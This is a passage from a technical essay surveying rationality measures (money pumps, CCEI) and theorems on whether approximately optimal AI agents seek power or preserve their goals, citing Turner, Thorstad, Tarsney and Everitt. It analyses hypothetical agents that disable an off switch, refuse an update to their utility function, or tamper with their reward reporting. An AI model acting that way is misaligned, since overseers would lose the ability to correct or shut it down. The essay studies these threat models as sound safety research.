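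The assumption that money has a constant value also matters. Suppose someone buys one loaf of bread for 1 and, after payday, two loaves at 2 each. These purchases contain no revealed-preference cycle, and an ordinary utility function with a separate budget for each period can explain both. But buying two loaves at the lower price and one at the higher would have cost 4 instead of 5, so the total money pump is 1, or 20% of their spending. A quasilinear maximiser, for whom money has a constant value, would never buy more at a higher price, but someone with more money to spend might reasonably do so.

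The total money pump can therefore be positive when GARP holds. Treating the value of money as constant is a reasonable approximation for small purchases, but with large ones a trader may profit just because the agent was richer at some times than at others.

### Can the indices rank agents by how rational they are?

Echenique describes two consumers, Alice and Bob, who each have two sets of preferences. Under the first they spend 10% of their budget on one good and 90% on another, and under the second they do the reverse. Alice uses the second set in one period out of ten, and Bob uses it in every second period. Alice seems much more consistent, but both have a CCEI of 0.8.

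| Measure | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Periods with the second set of preferences | 1 in 10 | 5 in 10 |
| CCEI | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mean money pump index, cycles of two purchases | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total money pump, out of spending of 10 | 0.6 | 3 |

We can calculate the last two rows from the prices and purchases in Echenique's example. The mean index fails to distinguish Alice from Bob for much the same reason as the CCEI. Bob has many more cycles, but all the cycles are equally severe, so the averages are the same. The total money pump does distinguish them, because a trader can exploit Alice's unusual purchase only once.

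In another of Echenique's examples, the total money pump as well is larger for the consumer whose preferences change less. Two consumers again have two sets of preferences each. The first divides their spending equally between two goods in one period and between two different goods in the next. The second spends almost everything on one good in one period and on a different good in the next. The second consumer's preferences change more, as measured by the distance between their spending shares. But the second consumer buys goods whose prices double between periods, while half of the first consumer's spending goes on goods whose prices triple. Swapping the purchases would save the first consumer 58% and the second only 50%.

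Echenique acknowledges that the distance between spending shares is an arbitrary measure of how much preferences change. Even so, the example shows that a trader's profit depends on prices as well as on the agent. In a further example, the same change of preferences gives a CCEI of 0.2 at one pair of prices and no cycles at another.

### Does consistency carry over from one setting to another?

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, compared how consistently the same people choose in an experiment and in a supermarket. They recruited 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China and had records of their meat and vegetable purchases over 24 months. In the experiment, each customer made 22 choices about how to divide 100 tokens between two accounts, knowing that only one account, chosen at random, would pay out.

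The average CCEI was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but there was practically no correlation between a person's two scores. Scores on the money pump index and two other measures were also practically uncorrelated across the two settings, so someone who was hard to exploit in the experiment was about as likely as anyone else to be hard to exploit in the supermarket.

Correlations were higher within each setting, though still modest. In a second experiment with 302 people, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between choices about risk and about sharing money with a stranger, 0.31 between risk and food, and 0.25 between sharing and food. Within the supermarket data, correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.17 between food categories and from 0.11 to 0.19 between years.

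Noise probably explains some of this. Monthly supermarket purchases are a rough record of a household's choices, and they depend on seasons and discounts. Chen and colleagues tested whether people's choices were significantly more consistent than the same choices shuffled at random among the budgets. They were for 77% of people in the experiment but only 23% in the supermarket, although the average scores were similar. Stronger assumptions about preferences raised the correlations within the supermarket data, but the correlation between the supermarket and the experiment remained close to zero.

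The four measures largely agreed within each setting, with an average correlation of 0.81. Cases like Alice and Bob are possible but apparently not typical of these data. The more serious problem is that a low exploitability score in one kind of choice is weak evidence about exploitability in another, so we should also be cautious about consistency tests on language models.

Computing the scores can be difficult too. With 25 purchases, there are more than a trillion cycles of length ten, and the exact mean money pump index is NP-hard to compute. Kader's method puts the purchases in a random order and uses that order to select a small set of cycles from which all the others can be constructed. For 25 purchases, this set has 576 cycles. Repeating this for many random orders, and correcting for how often each cycle length appears, gives an estimate that converges to the true mean. On supermarket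 data from 396 households with inconsistent purchases, Kader obtained estimates within seconds. These were close to earlier estimates that used only cycles of up to four purchases.

The total money pump is much easier to compute than the average severity of all the cycles, because finding the trader's best plan means solving a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem.

### Agents that no trader can exploit

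The theorem of Lanier and colleagues applies to a consumer who buys a definite bundle at every set of prices. An agent can also protect itself from money pumps by being careful about which trades it accepts, even if it doesn't have a maximiser's preferences.

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) describes an agent with no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If the agent were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg, but it still has no preference when the dollar is added. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. The agent's preferences violate completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two lotteries, so no utility function over these outcomes can represent them.

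A trader might try to exploit the gap. The agent first chooses between taking the egg with a dollar and carrying on. If it carries on, it chooses between the album and the egg alone. It has no preference between the album and either version of the egg, so it might carry on and then take the egg alone, which leaves it a dollar worse off than if it had accepted the first offer.

The agent's preferences don't compel it to do this, and it can avoid the loss by following a rule never to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has turned down the egg with a dollar, the rule requires it to take the album. Thornley proves that the rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming and it can work out its own later choices. If every later outcome were worse than something on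 offer now, the agent would have foreseen this and not carried on, so at least one permitted outcome always remains. A permitted outcome can't be worse than a forbidden one, because by transitivity it would then be worse than an option the agent had turned down, and the rule would forbid it too.

Such an agent loses nothing to money pumps that target its preferential gaps. Thornley concludes that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has published money-pump arguments for all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but his arguments for transitivity, continuity and independence assume the fourth axiom, completeness.

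Refusing to trade is an even simpler defence. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) describes an earlier argument by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth about an agent that prefers mushroom pizza when it has mushroom and anchovy when it has anchovy. It never swaps one for the other, so nobody can lead it through a cycle of trades. Wentworth later changed his mind and argued that incomplete preferences lead to worse results by the agent's own standards.

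For example, suppose an agent prefers large pizzas to small ones of the same kind, but has no preference between a mushroom pizza and an anchovy pizza, whatever their sizes. It is equally likely to start with a small mushroom pizza or a small anchovy pizza, and someone then offers to exchange it for a large pizza of the other kind. The agent is equally likely to end up with either kind whether it always refuses or always accepts, but its pizza will be large only if it accepts. Always accepting is therefore better, though neither refusal goes against any of its preferences. Exploitability doesn't include this loss, because no trader gains from it.

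An agent with incomplete preferences could avoid the loss by comparing whole plans before it starts. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) gives theorems in defence of such agents. This matters for AI safety because Thornley's proposal for building AI systems that let people shut them down relies on preferential gaps. A common worry is that avoiding losses gradually makes such an agent behave as if its gaps were ordinary preferences, which is called trammelling. In Thornley's example, turning down the egg with a dollar commits the agent to choosing the album over the egg alone. One reader of the paper objected that Petersen's approach makes all the trammelling happen at the start instead of preventing it.

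### Which traders count?

Exploitability depends on what the traders know and can do. Lanier and colleagues prove that if prices and purchases follow a stable random pattern, a trader who knows only how often each price and each purchase occurs can make as much per period in the long run as one who foresees everything. A trader like the one in the two-good example may therefore not need to know the consumer's purchases in advance.

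In other cases, the traders' abilities make a large difference. Logical induction, a method that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016 for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, limits the traders' computing power. Each probability can be seen as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. If a reasoner prices two logically equivalent statements at 0.4 and 0.6, a trader who knows they are equivalent can buy the first ticket, sell the second and make 0.2, whether the statements are true or false.

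To be safe from every possible trader, the reasoner would have to recognise all logical equivalences immediately, which no computer can do. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider only traders whose strategies a computer can carry out in polynomial time, and require that none of them can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. They prove that a computable method can meet this standard, though theirs is far too slow for practical use.

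A reasoner that meets the standard may still have inconsistent probabilities at any given time. It can lose money to a trader with more computing power, and it can lose a limited amount even to the traders the standard covers. The standard also applies only to beliefs, so it doesn't require the reasoner to have a utility function.

The result also depends on which goods are traded. Traders who offer only electricity and spare parts might find that a plant agent is perfectly consistent about both, but they wouldn't learn what it would do about its off switch.

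### Restricting what preferences can be about

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) take a different approach, without traders. They answer the objection that everything maximises some utility function by requiring the agent's utility to depend only on the final state of the world.

In Wentworth and Lorell's model, the world moves from state to state in a fixed number of steps. The current state and the agent's action fully determine the next state. The agent's choice can depend only on the time and the current state. A utility function that gives every final state the same value is trivial, because every policy maximises it. Wentworth and Lorell prove that some policies maximise only trivial utility functions over final states, and they identify exactly which ones.

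In their simplest example, the agent can move from any state to any other at every step, but always stays where it is. If this policy is optimal, each state must be at least as good as every other, so all states have the same value. The pizza agent that never trades behaves this way. No trader can exploit it, but it maximises a utility function over toppings only if that function makes them all equally good.

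The general proof works backwards from the final states, giving each state the value of the best final state the agent can reach from it. Suppose the agent moves to state A in one situation when it could have moved to B, and to B in another when it could have moved to A. If both choices are optimal, A and B must have equal value, and so must the final states the agent goes on to reach from them. If these equalities link all the final states, directly or through other final states, only a trivial utility function fits, one that gives them all the same value. Otherwise, the final states fall into separate groups. The agent's remaining choices never form a cycle, so one can rank the groups and use the ranks as utilities.

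To apply the result to the off-switch example, suppose the plant agent knows whether the operators will press the switch, and can also stop the plant itself. If it always leaves the decision to them, it sometimes lets the plant stop when it could have kept it running, and sometimes lets it run when it could have stopped it. If the final state records only whether the plant is running, the agent can't be maximising any utility function over final states except the trivial one that values both states equally. Yet its behaviour is sensible if it also cares about how the plant came to run or stop.

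Wentworth and Lorell note that the theorem extends to approximate optimality, where an inconsistent choice between two states shows that their values differ by at most ε, rather than that they are equal. This version needs a fixed scale, so suppose the best and worst final states differ by 1 in value and are linked by a chain of k inconsistent choices. Each choice covers at most ε of that difference, so ε must be at least 1/k. If k is 4, the agent must lose at least 0.25 in some situation, but if k is 100, it might never lose more than 0.01.

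In the model, the agent knows exactly what state it is in, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the proof fails without this assumption. The agent also has no memory apart from the state of the world, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to Thornley's agent, which has to remember which options it has turned down. One could include the agent's memory in the state, but then the final states would differ in what the agent remembers, and utility could depend on that too.

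Wentworth and Lorell consider the restriction to final states central to the theorem. An agent that mainly pursues distant goals has to make its earlier choices fit together, whereas one that cares about each step for its own sake can do anything. One reader of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* agreed that a maximiser that cares only about final states would be more worrying, but asked why we should expect a superintelligent AI to be one. The theorem doesn't provide a reason, because it assumes that utility depends only on the final state.

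## Under which measures do approximate maximisers still seek power?

Of the four measures, only closeness in behaviour guarantees that an approximate maximiser will probably seek power wherever a maximiser would. An agent with low regret, or with a slightly wrong utility function, is guaranteed to seek power only when power is worth more than its errors. An agent that loses little to traders may have no interest in power. Most of the mathematics on this subject concerns exact maximisers, so this section starts with them.

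### The theorem for optimal policies

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved the best-known result. Their agent moves between finitely many states, always knows which state it is in, and receives a reward at each step that depends only on that state. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by how well an optimal agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions:

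POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s) − R(s)].

Here V\*(s) is the best achievable value from state s under reward function R, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step.

Suppose the rewards of different states are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Permanent shutdown then has a power of 1/2, the average of one such reward. A state from which the agent can move to either of two others and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two rewards.

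The result depends on which reward functions go into the average. If nearly all of them reward shutdown, shutdown is the most powerful state. Turner and his co-authors avoid this choice by counting permutations. They consider every way of rearranging a reward function's rewards among the states. One option beats another for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations strictly favour the first option as strictly favour the second.

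Suppose an agent can go left into permanent shutdown, or go right and then settle in state A or state B. If the reward is 1 for shutdown, 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B, going left is optimal. These three rewards can be assigned to the three states in six ways. Shutdown gets the 1 in two of them, and going right is optimal in the other four.

The proof pairs each reward function that makes going left strictly better with one that makes going right strictly better, by swapping the rewards of shutdown and A. Different functions remain different after the swap, so going right is strictly better for at least as many reward functions as going left is.

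Turner and colleagues prove that the action with more options tends to be optimal at every discount rate if two conditions hold. First, the futures available after that action must contain a copy of those available after the other action, meaning that swapping some pairs of states turns every future in the smaller set into one in the larger set. Second, the agent must have no other way to reach the states involved. They prove separately, under a slightly different condition, that the action with more options tends to lead to more power.

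Few environments are symmetrical enough for this version, but a second theorem covers agents that maximise their long-run average reward. Rewards along the way don't affect that average, so only the states or cycles in which the agent could end up need to match. Permanent shutdown is a single final state, while an agent that keeps running can usually choose from many. If the agent could settle in n other final states, shutdown is strictly best for at most 1 in n + 1 permutations of any reward function. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghosts, although few of them resemble the game's own score.

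An action can still lead to more power without being optimal for most reward functions. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads to a state from which the agent can reach three resting places, and another leads more directly to two of the three. With independent uniform rewards, the first action leads to more power (3/4 against 2/3) but is optimal for only a third of reward functions. For the other two thirds, the second action reaches the best resting place more directly.

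Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that in most real tasks the agent can't see the whole state. They don't claim to have proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

### What survives for ε-optimal agents

The claim about the power of states still holds if the agent is slightly suboptimal. An agent is ε-optimal here if, from every state, it loses at most ε per step on average compared with an optimal agent, with later steps discounted. What it achieves from a state is then within ε of the optimum for each reward function, and so also on average over all reward functions. In the example with A and B, the right-hand state is worth at least 2/3 − ε on average to such an agent, while shutdown is worth 1/2 whatever the agent does. The right-hand state therefore remains more powerful for any ε below 1/6.

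This holds for every ε-optimal agent, but it describes only how well the agent would do from each state. The agent may never visit a state from which it would do well.

The known result for actions is weaker. It compares the share of goals for which at least one ε-optimal policy takes each action. As ε approaches zero, these shares approach the shares for exact maximisers. So if seeking power is optimal for strictly more goals than the alternative, it is also ε-optimal for strictly more goals when ε is below some threshold. That threshold depends on the environment and may be tiny. If ε is as large as the range of rewards, every policy is ε-optimal for every goal, so both shares are 100%.

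Even when ε is small enough, the result shows only that the permitted policies include one that seeks power. An agent may choose among its permitted policies by a rule that favours not seeking power.

### One option against many

We can calculate how much this matters in a simple case. Suppose an agent chooses between a single option, such as shutdown, and n other options, and that their utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Let X be the utility of the single option and M the highest utility among the others. An ε-optimal agent that doesn't randomise must choose from the larger set if M − X is greater than ε, and must choose the single option if X − M is greater than ε. Otherwise it may do either. The probabilities of the two forced choices are

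P(M − X > ε) = n/(n + 1) − ε + εⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1),

P(X − M > ε) = (1 − ε)ⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1).

For an ε of 0.1, the shares of goals are as follows:

| Other options (n) | Must choose from the larger set | Must choose the single option | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 40.5% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 56.7% | 24.3% | 19.0% |
| 5 | 73.3% | 8.9% | 17.8% |
| 10 | 80.9% | 2.9% | 16.2% |
| 100 | 89.0% | practically 0% | 11.0% |

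When the choice is between one option and a set of two others, an exact maximiser chooses from the larger set for two thirds of goals. An approximate maximiser with an ε of 0.1 must do so for only 57% of goals, and one with an ε of 0.17 for slightly less than half.

As n grows, the forced share approaches 90% instead of 100%. For a tenth of goals, the single option has a utility above 0.9, so no other option can beat it by more than 0.1, however many there are. The share of goals for which an exact maximiser chooses the single option shrinks towards zero.

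Typical ε-optimal agents therefore behave in ways that ε-optimality does not require. An agent that accepts shutdown unless another option is better by more than 0.1 will accept it for 43% of goals when there are two other options, and for 11% when there are 100. An agent that instead picks at random among all the options within 0.1 of the best has no bias towards any of them, so it accepts shutdown exactly as often as a maximiser does, which is a third of the time in the first case and about 1% in the second.

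These numbers assume that the agent's choice determines the outcome. In the off-switch example, the operators intervene with probability 0.05, so disabling the switch gains only 0.05 × (M − X), where M is the utility of continuing and X is the utility of stopping. This gain is at most 0.05, so with an ε of 0.1 the agent does not have to disable the switch, whatever its goal. With an ε of 0.01, it has to disable the switch if M − X exceeds 0.2, which is true for 47% of goals when n is 2 and 79% when n is 100.

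### Retargetability

The result depends on whether the agent's decision procedure is retargetable, meaning that its choices move to new outcomes when its utility function changes to favour them. Maximisation doesn't seem to be the cause, since random choice among good options leads to power just as often in this example.

Suppose an agent's choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options. If it chooses shutdown with some probability, then swapping the utilities of shutdown and any one of the n other options makes it choose that other option with the same probability. Therefore, averaged over all permutations of the utility function, the agent chooses every option equally often, so its average probability of choosing shutdown is 1/(n + 1).

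This argument applies to satisficers, which choose at random among all options above some threshold of expected utility. It also applies to Boltzmann choosers, which favour better options without always taking the best, to agents that draw a few options at random and take the best of those, and even to an agent that always minimises expected utility. The argument also applies to mixtures of these procedures, such as an agent that satisfices half the time and maximises the other half. So making an agent less ambitious does not, by itself, make it less inclined to seek power across the range of possible goals.

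Quantilizers are a partial exception. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over options, ranks the options by expected utility and draws at random from the top part of the distribution. If the base distribution is uniform, the argument above still applies.

But suppose the base distribution puts 80% on accepting shutdown and 10% on each of two alternatives, and the agent draws from the top half. It always accepts shutdown if that is the best option, 80% of the time if it is second best, and 60% of the time if it is the worst. Averaged over goals, it accepts shutdown 80% of the time, compared with a third of the time under the uniform base. Changing the utilities changes this agent's choices only a little. Imitators are even harder to retarget, since a system that copies operators who never touch the switch has no utility function to permute.

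Retargetability also requires the agent to be able to carry out what it chooses. Suppose an agent must press the correct one of two buttons ten times in a row to avoid shutdown, after which it can bring about any of 100 outcomes. An agent that presses buttons at random is shut down 1,023 times out of 1,024. An agent that picks at random from the 101 outcomes, including shutdown, and then reaches the one it picked is shut down once in 101 times. Random choice therefore usually leads to power when the agent chooses among outcomes, most of which require power, rather than among individual actions.

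An agent's knowledge can change which option gives it more power. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that can go left, where two final states are easy to reach, or right, where there are three. But two of the states on the right can each be reached by only one action out of an astronomically large number. If rewards are independent and uniform, going right gives an optimal agent a power of 3/4, and going left gives it 2/3. An agent that learns by trial and error will practically never discover the two rare actions. Going right then gives it one known final state and a power of 1/2, so it does better by going left.

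It is much less clear whether training makes real AI systems retargetable. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli conjectured in a follow-up paper that different reward settings would train different internal goals into a capable agent, and that most settings would therefore produce agents that tend to seek power. Thorstad (2024) replies in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that this conjecture goes well beyond the formal results and needs its own detailed argument. One could test part of the conjecture by changing the reward in a simulated environment and checking whether the trained agent's behaviour changes to match.

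### Utility distance, behavioural distance and exploitability

An agent that exactly maximises a slightly wrong utility function is still an exact maximiser, so the theorem for optimal policies applies to it. A small utility distance also links the agent's behaviour to the intended function. As we saw, the agent can't avoid an action altogether if its utility distance is below half the action's margin under the intended function.

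In the example with n options, a utility distance of 0.05 has the same effect as an ε of 0.1. With two options besides shutdown, the agent must choose one of those two for 57% of intended goals and shutdown for 24%. Its choice in the remaining 19% depends on its errors. If the errors don't systematically favour any option, the agent's own utility function is another random goal, and it chooses from the larger set two thirds of the time. If the errors always raise the utility of shutdown by 0.05 and lower the others by 0.05, the agent accepts shutdown for 43% of intended goals.

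As we saw, any agent at a small behavioural distance from a maximiser probably does what the maximiser probably does, with no condition on margins. Suppose an agent stays within 0.1 of the corresponding maximiser for every goal, and there are again two other options. It chooses from the larger set with probability at least 0.9 for two thirds of goals and at most 0.1 for the remaining third. Averaged over goals, the probability is between 0.6 and 0.7. This conclusion applies only if the distance is small in situations that offer a chance of power, which is hard to check.

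Without further assumptions, we cannot infer from low exploitability whether an agent seeks power, because an agent that consistently prefers shutdown or one that refuses every trade loses nothing to traders.

To draw a conclusion about power, we would have to include control over the agent's own future among the goods on offer and know how much the agent would pay for it. A low score would then show only that the agent's prices are consistent, and an agent with consistent prices might still pay to give control away.

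### Does counting reward functions tell us what real agents will do?

Thorstad argues that power-seeking theorems give little support to the claim that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity. He doubts that a count of permutations can replace facts about how people design AI systems. A particular agent acts on the reward function it has, or on its own uncertainty about rewards, so other permutations don't affect its choices. The count matters only if designers could easily have ended up with one of those permutations instead, and the theorem doesn't show whether they could have.

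His Dreamland example shows how much the count depends on how the states are described. Designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states. The agent might count sheep there, for instance, but it can never leave. By the theorem's logic, most reward functions now favour entering Dreamland.

In the example with two other options, shutdown is the best choice for a third of goals. If we split shutdown into ten states with independent utilities, the share rises to 10 out of 12, or 83%. If all ten states have the same utility, it remains a third.

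Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. A sophisticated agent might value all the states in Dreamland alike, but then how agents evaluate states matters, and counting states is no longer enough. If agents would instead prefer Dreamland, designers have a simple way to make them safe.

The theorem holds however likely each permutation is, so the objection doesn't refute it. Turner and colleagues point out that some permutations may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may be hard to find a reward function without bad incentives to seek power. Still, the objection shows that the 1/(n + 1) share is not a forecast. To use it as one, we would need evidence from studying trained AI systems that they assign independent values to the states we have listed.

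Thorstad makes a similar point about morality. Someone who meets an old lady can help her, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most permutations of the true moral values rank another option above helping, but that is no reason to expect a reasonably moral person to harm her. The analogy is fair as long as the agent has some moral motivation. Those who worry about AI reply that intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular goals, but that is a separate premise that can't be derived from the theorem.

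Even an agent that values power might not seek much of it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He therefore distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

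In his view, the theorem of Turner and colleagues mainly supports the claim that agents tend to keep their options open and avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents that care enough about the future would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. An agent that regarded shutdown as best could even seek power in their sense by shutting itself down.

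A model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares comes closer to the claim about resources. It divides the universe into regions and lets an agent move resources between them. If the agent's concern for a region is at most c, and the agent can gain more than c elsewhere by taking the region's resources, every optimal strategy interferes with that region. For every ε-optimal strategy to do so, the gain would have to exceed c + ε. Thorstad objects that the agent's designers choose how much it cares about each region. If they gave the region where people live a high weight, the agent would move resources into it.

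He also finds it odd to model an agent clever enough to overpower humanity as a simple reward learner that can't consider reasons against doing so. Retargetability partly answers this objection because it covers many ways of making decisions, but it doesn't cover an agent that rejects certain plans whatever their expected utility. If such an agent refuses to disable its off switch, it will still refuse under every permutation of its utility function.

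### Power as a larger set of options

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) responds to some of these doubts with a more general model. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but he doesn't defend the whole argument that AI will be catastrophic. The agent in his model moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events, and its utility depends only on the final outcome. At each position, it can choose from a set of lotteries, and a more powerful position offers a larger set.

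He models ignorance about the agent's goals with a random utility function. Permuting the outcomes doesn't change its distribution, every region of possible utility functions has positive probability, and the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He then compares four ways in which one position can offer a larger set of lotteries than another.

| What the more powerful position offers | How a random maximiser chooses between the two |
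|---|---|
| Every lottery the other position offers, and some others | More likely to choose the more powerful position |
| Every lottery the other position offers, with room to shift probability a little in any direction | Certain to choose it |
| A relabelled copy of the other position's lotteries, and some others | At least as likely to choose it |
| A relabelled copy, with room to shift probability a little in any direction | More likely to choose it |

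Survival is the clearest application. An agent that has been destroyed can no longer affect the world, so only one lottery is left. If it survives, it can usually get much the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has other options as well. Free information also never removes an option, since the agent can ignore what it learns.

These results assume exact maximisers. They establish which option such an agent prefers, but not by how much, and even the strongest of them fails if the agent may accept a small loss of expected utility. Suppose one position offers a single lottery over three outcomes, with a fair chance of each. A second position lets the agent move up to 0.01 of probability from any outcome to any other. Every maximiser that isn't indifferent between all outcomes chooses the second position. But if utility runs from 0 to 1, the gain is at most 0.01, so an agent with an ε of 0.01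 may choose the first.

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, which leaves a 1/3 chance of each of the others. In the other position, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, which leaves a 1/6 chance of each of the others.

An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 prefers the first position (worth 1) to the second (worth 5/6), because the first protects it against the worst outcome. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 prefers the second position (worth 1/2) to the first (worth 1/3), because the second gives it a better chance of the best outcome. Unless we know which kind of agent is more common, we can't say which position is more powerful in a sense that predicts behaviour. The difference is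 about 0.17 in both cases, so an agent with an ε of 0.2 could choose either position.

Power predicts behaviour better when an agent has a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning it could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. No position is better for any maximiser. On a scale where the best outcome is worth 1, absolute power is worth 1, and its margin is 1 minus the value of the agent's other prospects. If those prospects are worth 0.5, the margin is 0.5, and an agent with an ε of 0.1 must take absolute power most of the time. If they are worth 0.95, the margin is 0.05, and the agent may ignore the opportunity.

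An attempt to gain power may also fail. Suppose success is worth 1, failure 0 and doing nothing 0.7. A maximiser makes the attempt if its chance of success is above 70%. An agent with an ε of 0.1 is certain to try only if the chance is above 80%, but it may try if the chance is as low as 60%. As with the off switch, a larger ε makes it harder to predict either that the agent will try or that it won't.

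Tarsney accepts that his results are less informative in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and pursuing it has serious drawbacks. He also considers agents that are intrinsically averse to seeking power. If this aversion can be arbitrarily strong, no kind of power is certain to attract every agent. He suggests that an agent we know nothing about is as likely to be intrinsically drawn to power as averse to it, so power may still attract more agents than it repels. That seems reasonable under complete ignorance, but less so for an AI system trained to accept correction.

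Finally, one agent's power in this sense doesn't have to reduce anyone else's. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends are ordering a pizza and all prefer mushrooms and green peppers. They are all so obliging that they would accept any toppings one of them proposed, so each has absolute power over the order. When agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power does limit another's. Tarsney leaves open under what conditions an agent that seeks power for itself would also try to take it from others.

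## Under which measures do approximate maximisers still preserve their goals?

An agent that exactly maximises a slightly wrong utility function preserves its goals, including the error, as firmly as any other maximiser. An ε-optimal agent can abandon its goals completely if it does so late enough, unless it must remain ε-optimal at every later step. Similar behaviour implies goal preservation only if the similarity covers whole histories. Low exploitability is barely relevant to goal preservation.

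For a single decision, preserving a goal works much like seeking power. Suppose the operators in the off-switch example offer the plant agent an optional update before the period begins. The update would change its utility function so that it leaves the switch alone. Under its present utility function, accepting is worth 0.96 and refusing is worth 1, because an agent that refuses can later disable the switch. A maximiser therefore refuses. The margin of refusing is 0.04, so an agent with an ε of 0.04 or more may accept the update.

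The problem becomes harder when an agent can change itself repeatedly, because each new version then chooses the next.

### A model in which agents choose their successors

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes such an agent formally. Each action consists of something the agent does in the world and its choice of policy for the next step. An agent that keeps choosing its present policy never modifies itself. In a second version of the model, the agent chooses its next utility function instead, and its later actions follow from that function.

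The agent can switch to any policy that has a name, such as a computer program, at any step. This deliberately exaggerates what real systems can do, because an agent that leaves its goals alone when it could change them at will would also do so with fewer opportunities. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the discount factor is γ. Everitt et al. also assume that the agent's utility function and beliefs are modification-independent, meaning they depend on what happens in the world and not on the modifications themselves.

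What such an agent does depends on how it evaluates the future. In one of the paper's examples, an agent plays chess by typing its moves, and its utility function rewards it for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command instead of a move. The command would replace its utility function with one that gives the maximum of 1 whatever happens. Three kinds of agent would respond differently:

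- A "hedonistic" agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have by then. It types the command, because every future then looks perfect.
- An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its present utility function but overlooks the effect of the change on its own later moves. It is indifferent, so it may type the command by accident.
- A "realistic" agent uses its present utility function and foresees the effect. It does not type the command, because its later self would have no reason to win.

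The main theorem applies to realistic agents that start with an optimal policy. At every later step, whatever the agent has observed, its current policy chooses an action that is as good, by the original utility function, as the one the original policy would have chosen.

The proof is by induction over time steps. Suppose the current policy still acts optimally by the original utility function. Choosing a successor that would act suboptimally after some observation would have a lower expected value than handing over to the original policy, because the model gives every observation a positive probability. An optimal policy therefore chooses a successor that also acts optimally, and the same reasoning applies to that successor's own choice.

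The theorem shows that self-modification preserves the agent's performance, but not necessarily its exact program. A maximiser may rewrite its code to run faster, or double all its utilities, since neither change affects how good its actions are. It may also adopt a policy that would act badly in situations that can't arise. An earlier result by Bill Hibbard showed only that some optimal policy leaves itself unmodified, whereas this theorem covers all optimal policies, however they break ties. The theorem doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the program that reports its wins, because that would change the agent's observations and leave its utility function as it was.

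*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that even perfectly rational agents need not preserve their goals. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to its goals. According to the paper, an agent doesn't break this rule by abandoning a goal, because it doesn't have to take the means to a goal it no longer has.

This objection challenges a claim about what rationality requires, and it does not refute the theorem. In Everitt and colleagues' model, choosing the next policy is an action that the agent evaluates while it still has the old goal. An agent that hands over to a worse successor is not maximising its present utility function over the whole future, whether or not we call it irrational. But the objection makes it harder to argue that an AI system will preserve its goals merely because it is rational.

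### How a small permitted loss can grow

Tětek and colleagues use the same model to study agents that are only ε-optimal. Suppose the agent is ε-optimal at the start, so that the whole future it sets in motion, including all its later modifications, is worth at most ε less than the best achievable. Let L be the expected loss at step t: how much less the agent will achieve from then on than it would if the original version took over again. This loss counts from step t, with no discounting back to the start. Then

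L ≤ min( ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ) ).

We can prove this by comparing the agent with a policy that makes the same choices until step t and then gives control back to the original version. This policy gains L on average measured from step t, which is γᵗ⁻¹ × L measured from the start. No policy can beat an ε-optimal agent by more than ε, so γᵗ⁻¹ × L ≤ ε, which gives the first limit. The second limit holds because an agent can't lose more than the most that any agent can earn.

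The next table uses ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, for which an agent can earn at most 10. The last column shows the bound 2ε/(1 − γ) for an agent that exactly maximises a utility function with an error of at most ε at every step.

| Step | Limit on loss, ε-optimal agent | Limit on loss, exact maximiser with utility error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 23 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| 45 | 1.03 | 0.2 |
| 67 | 10 | 0.2 |

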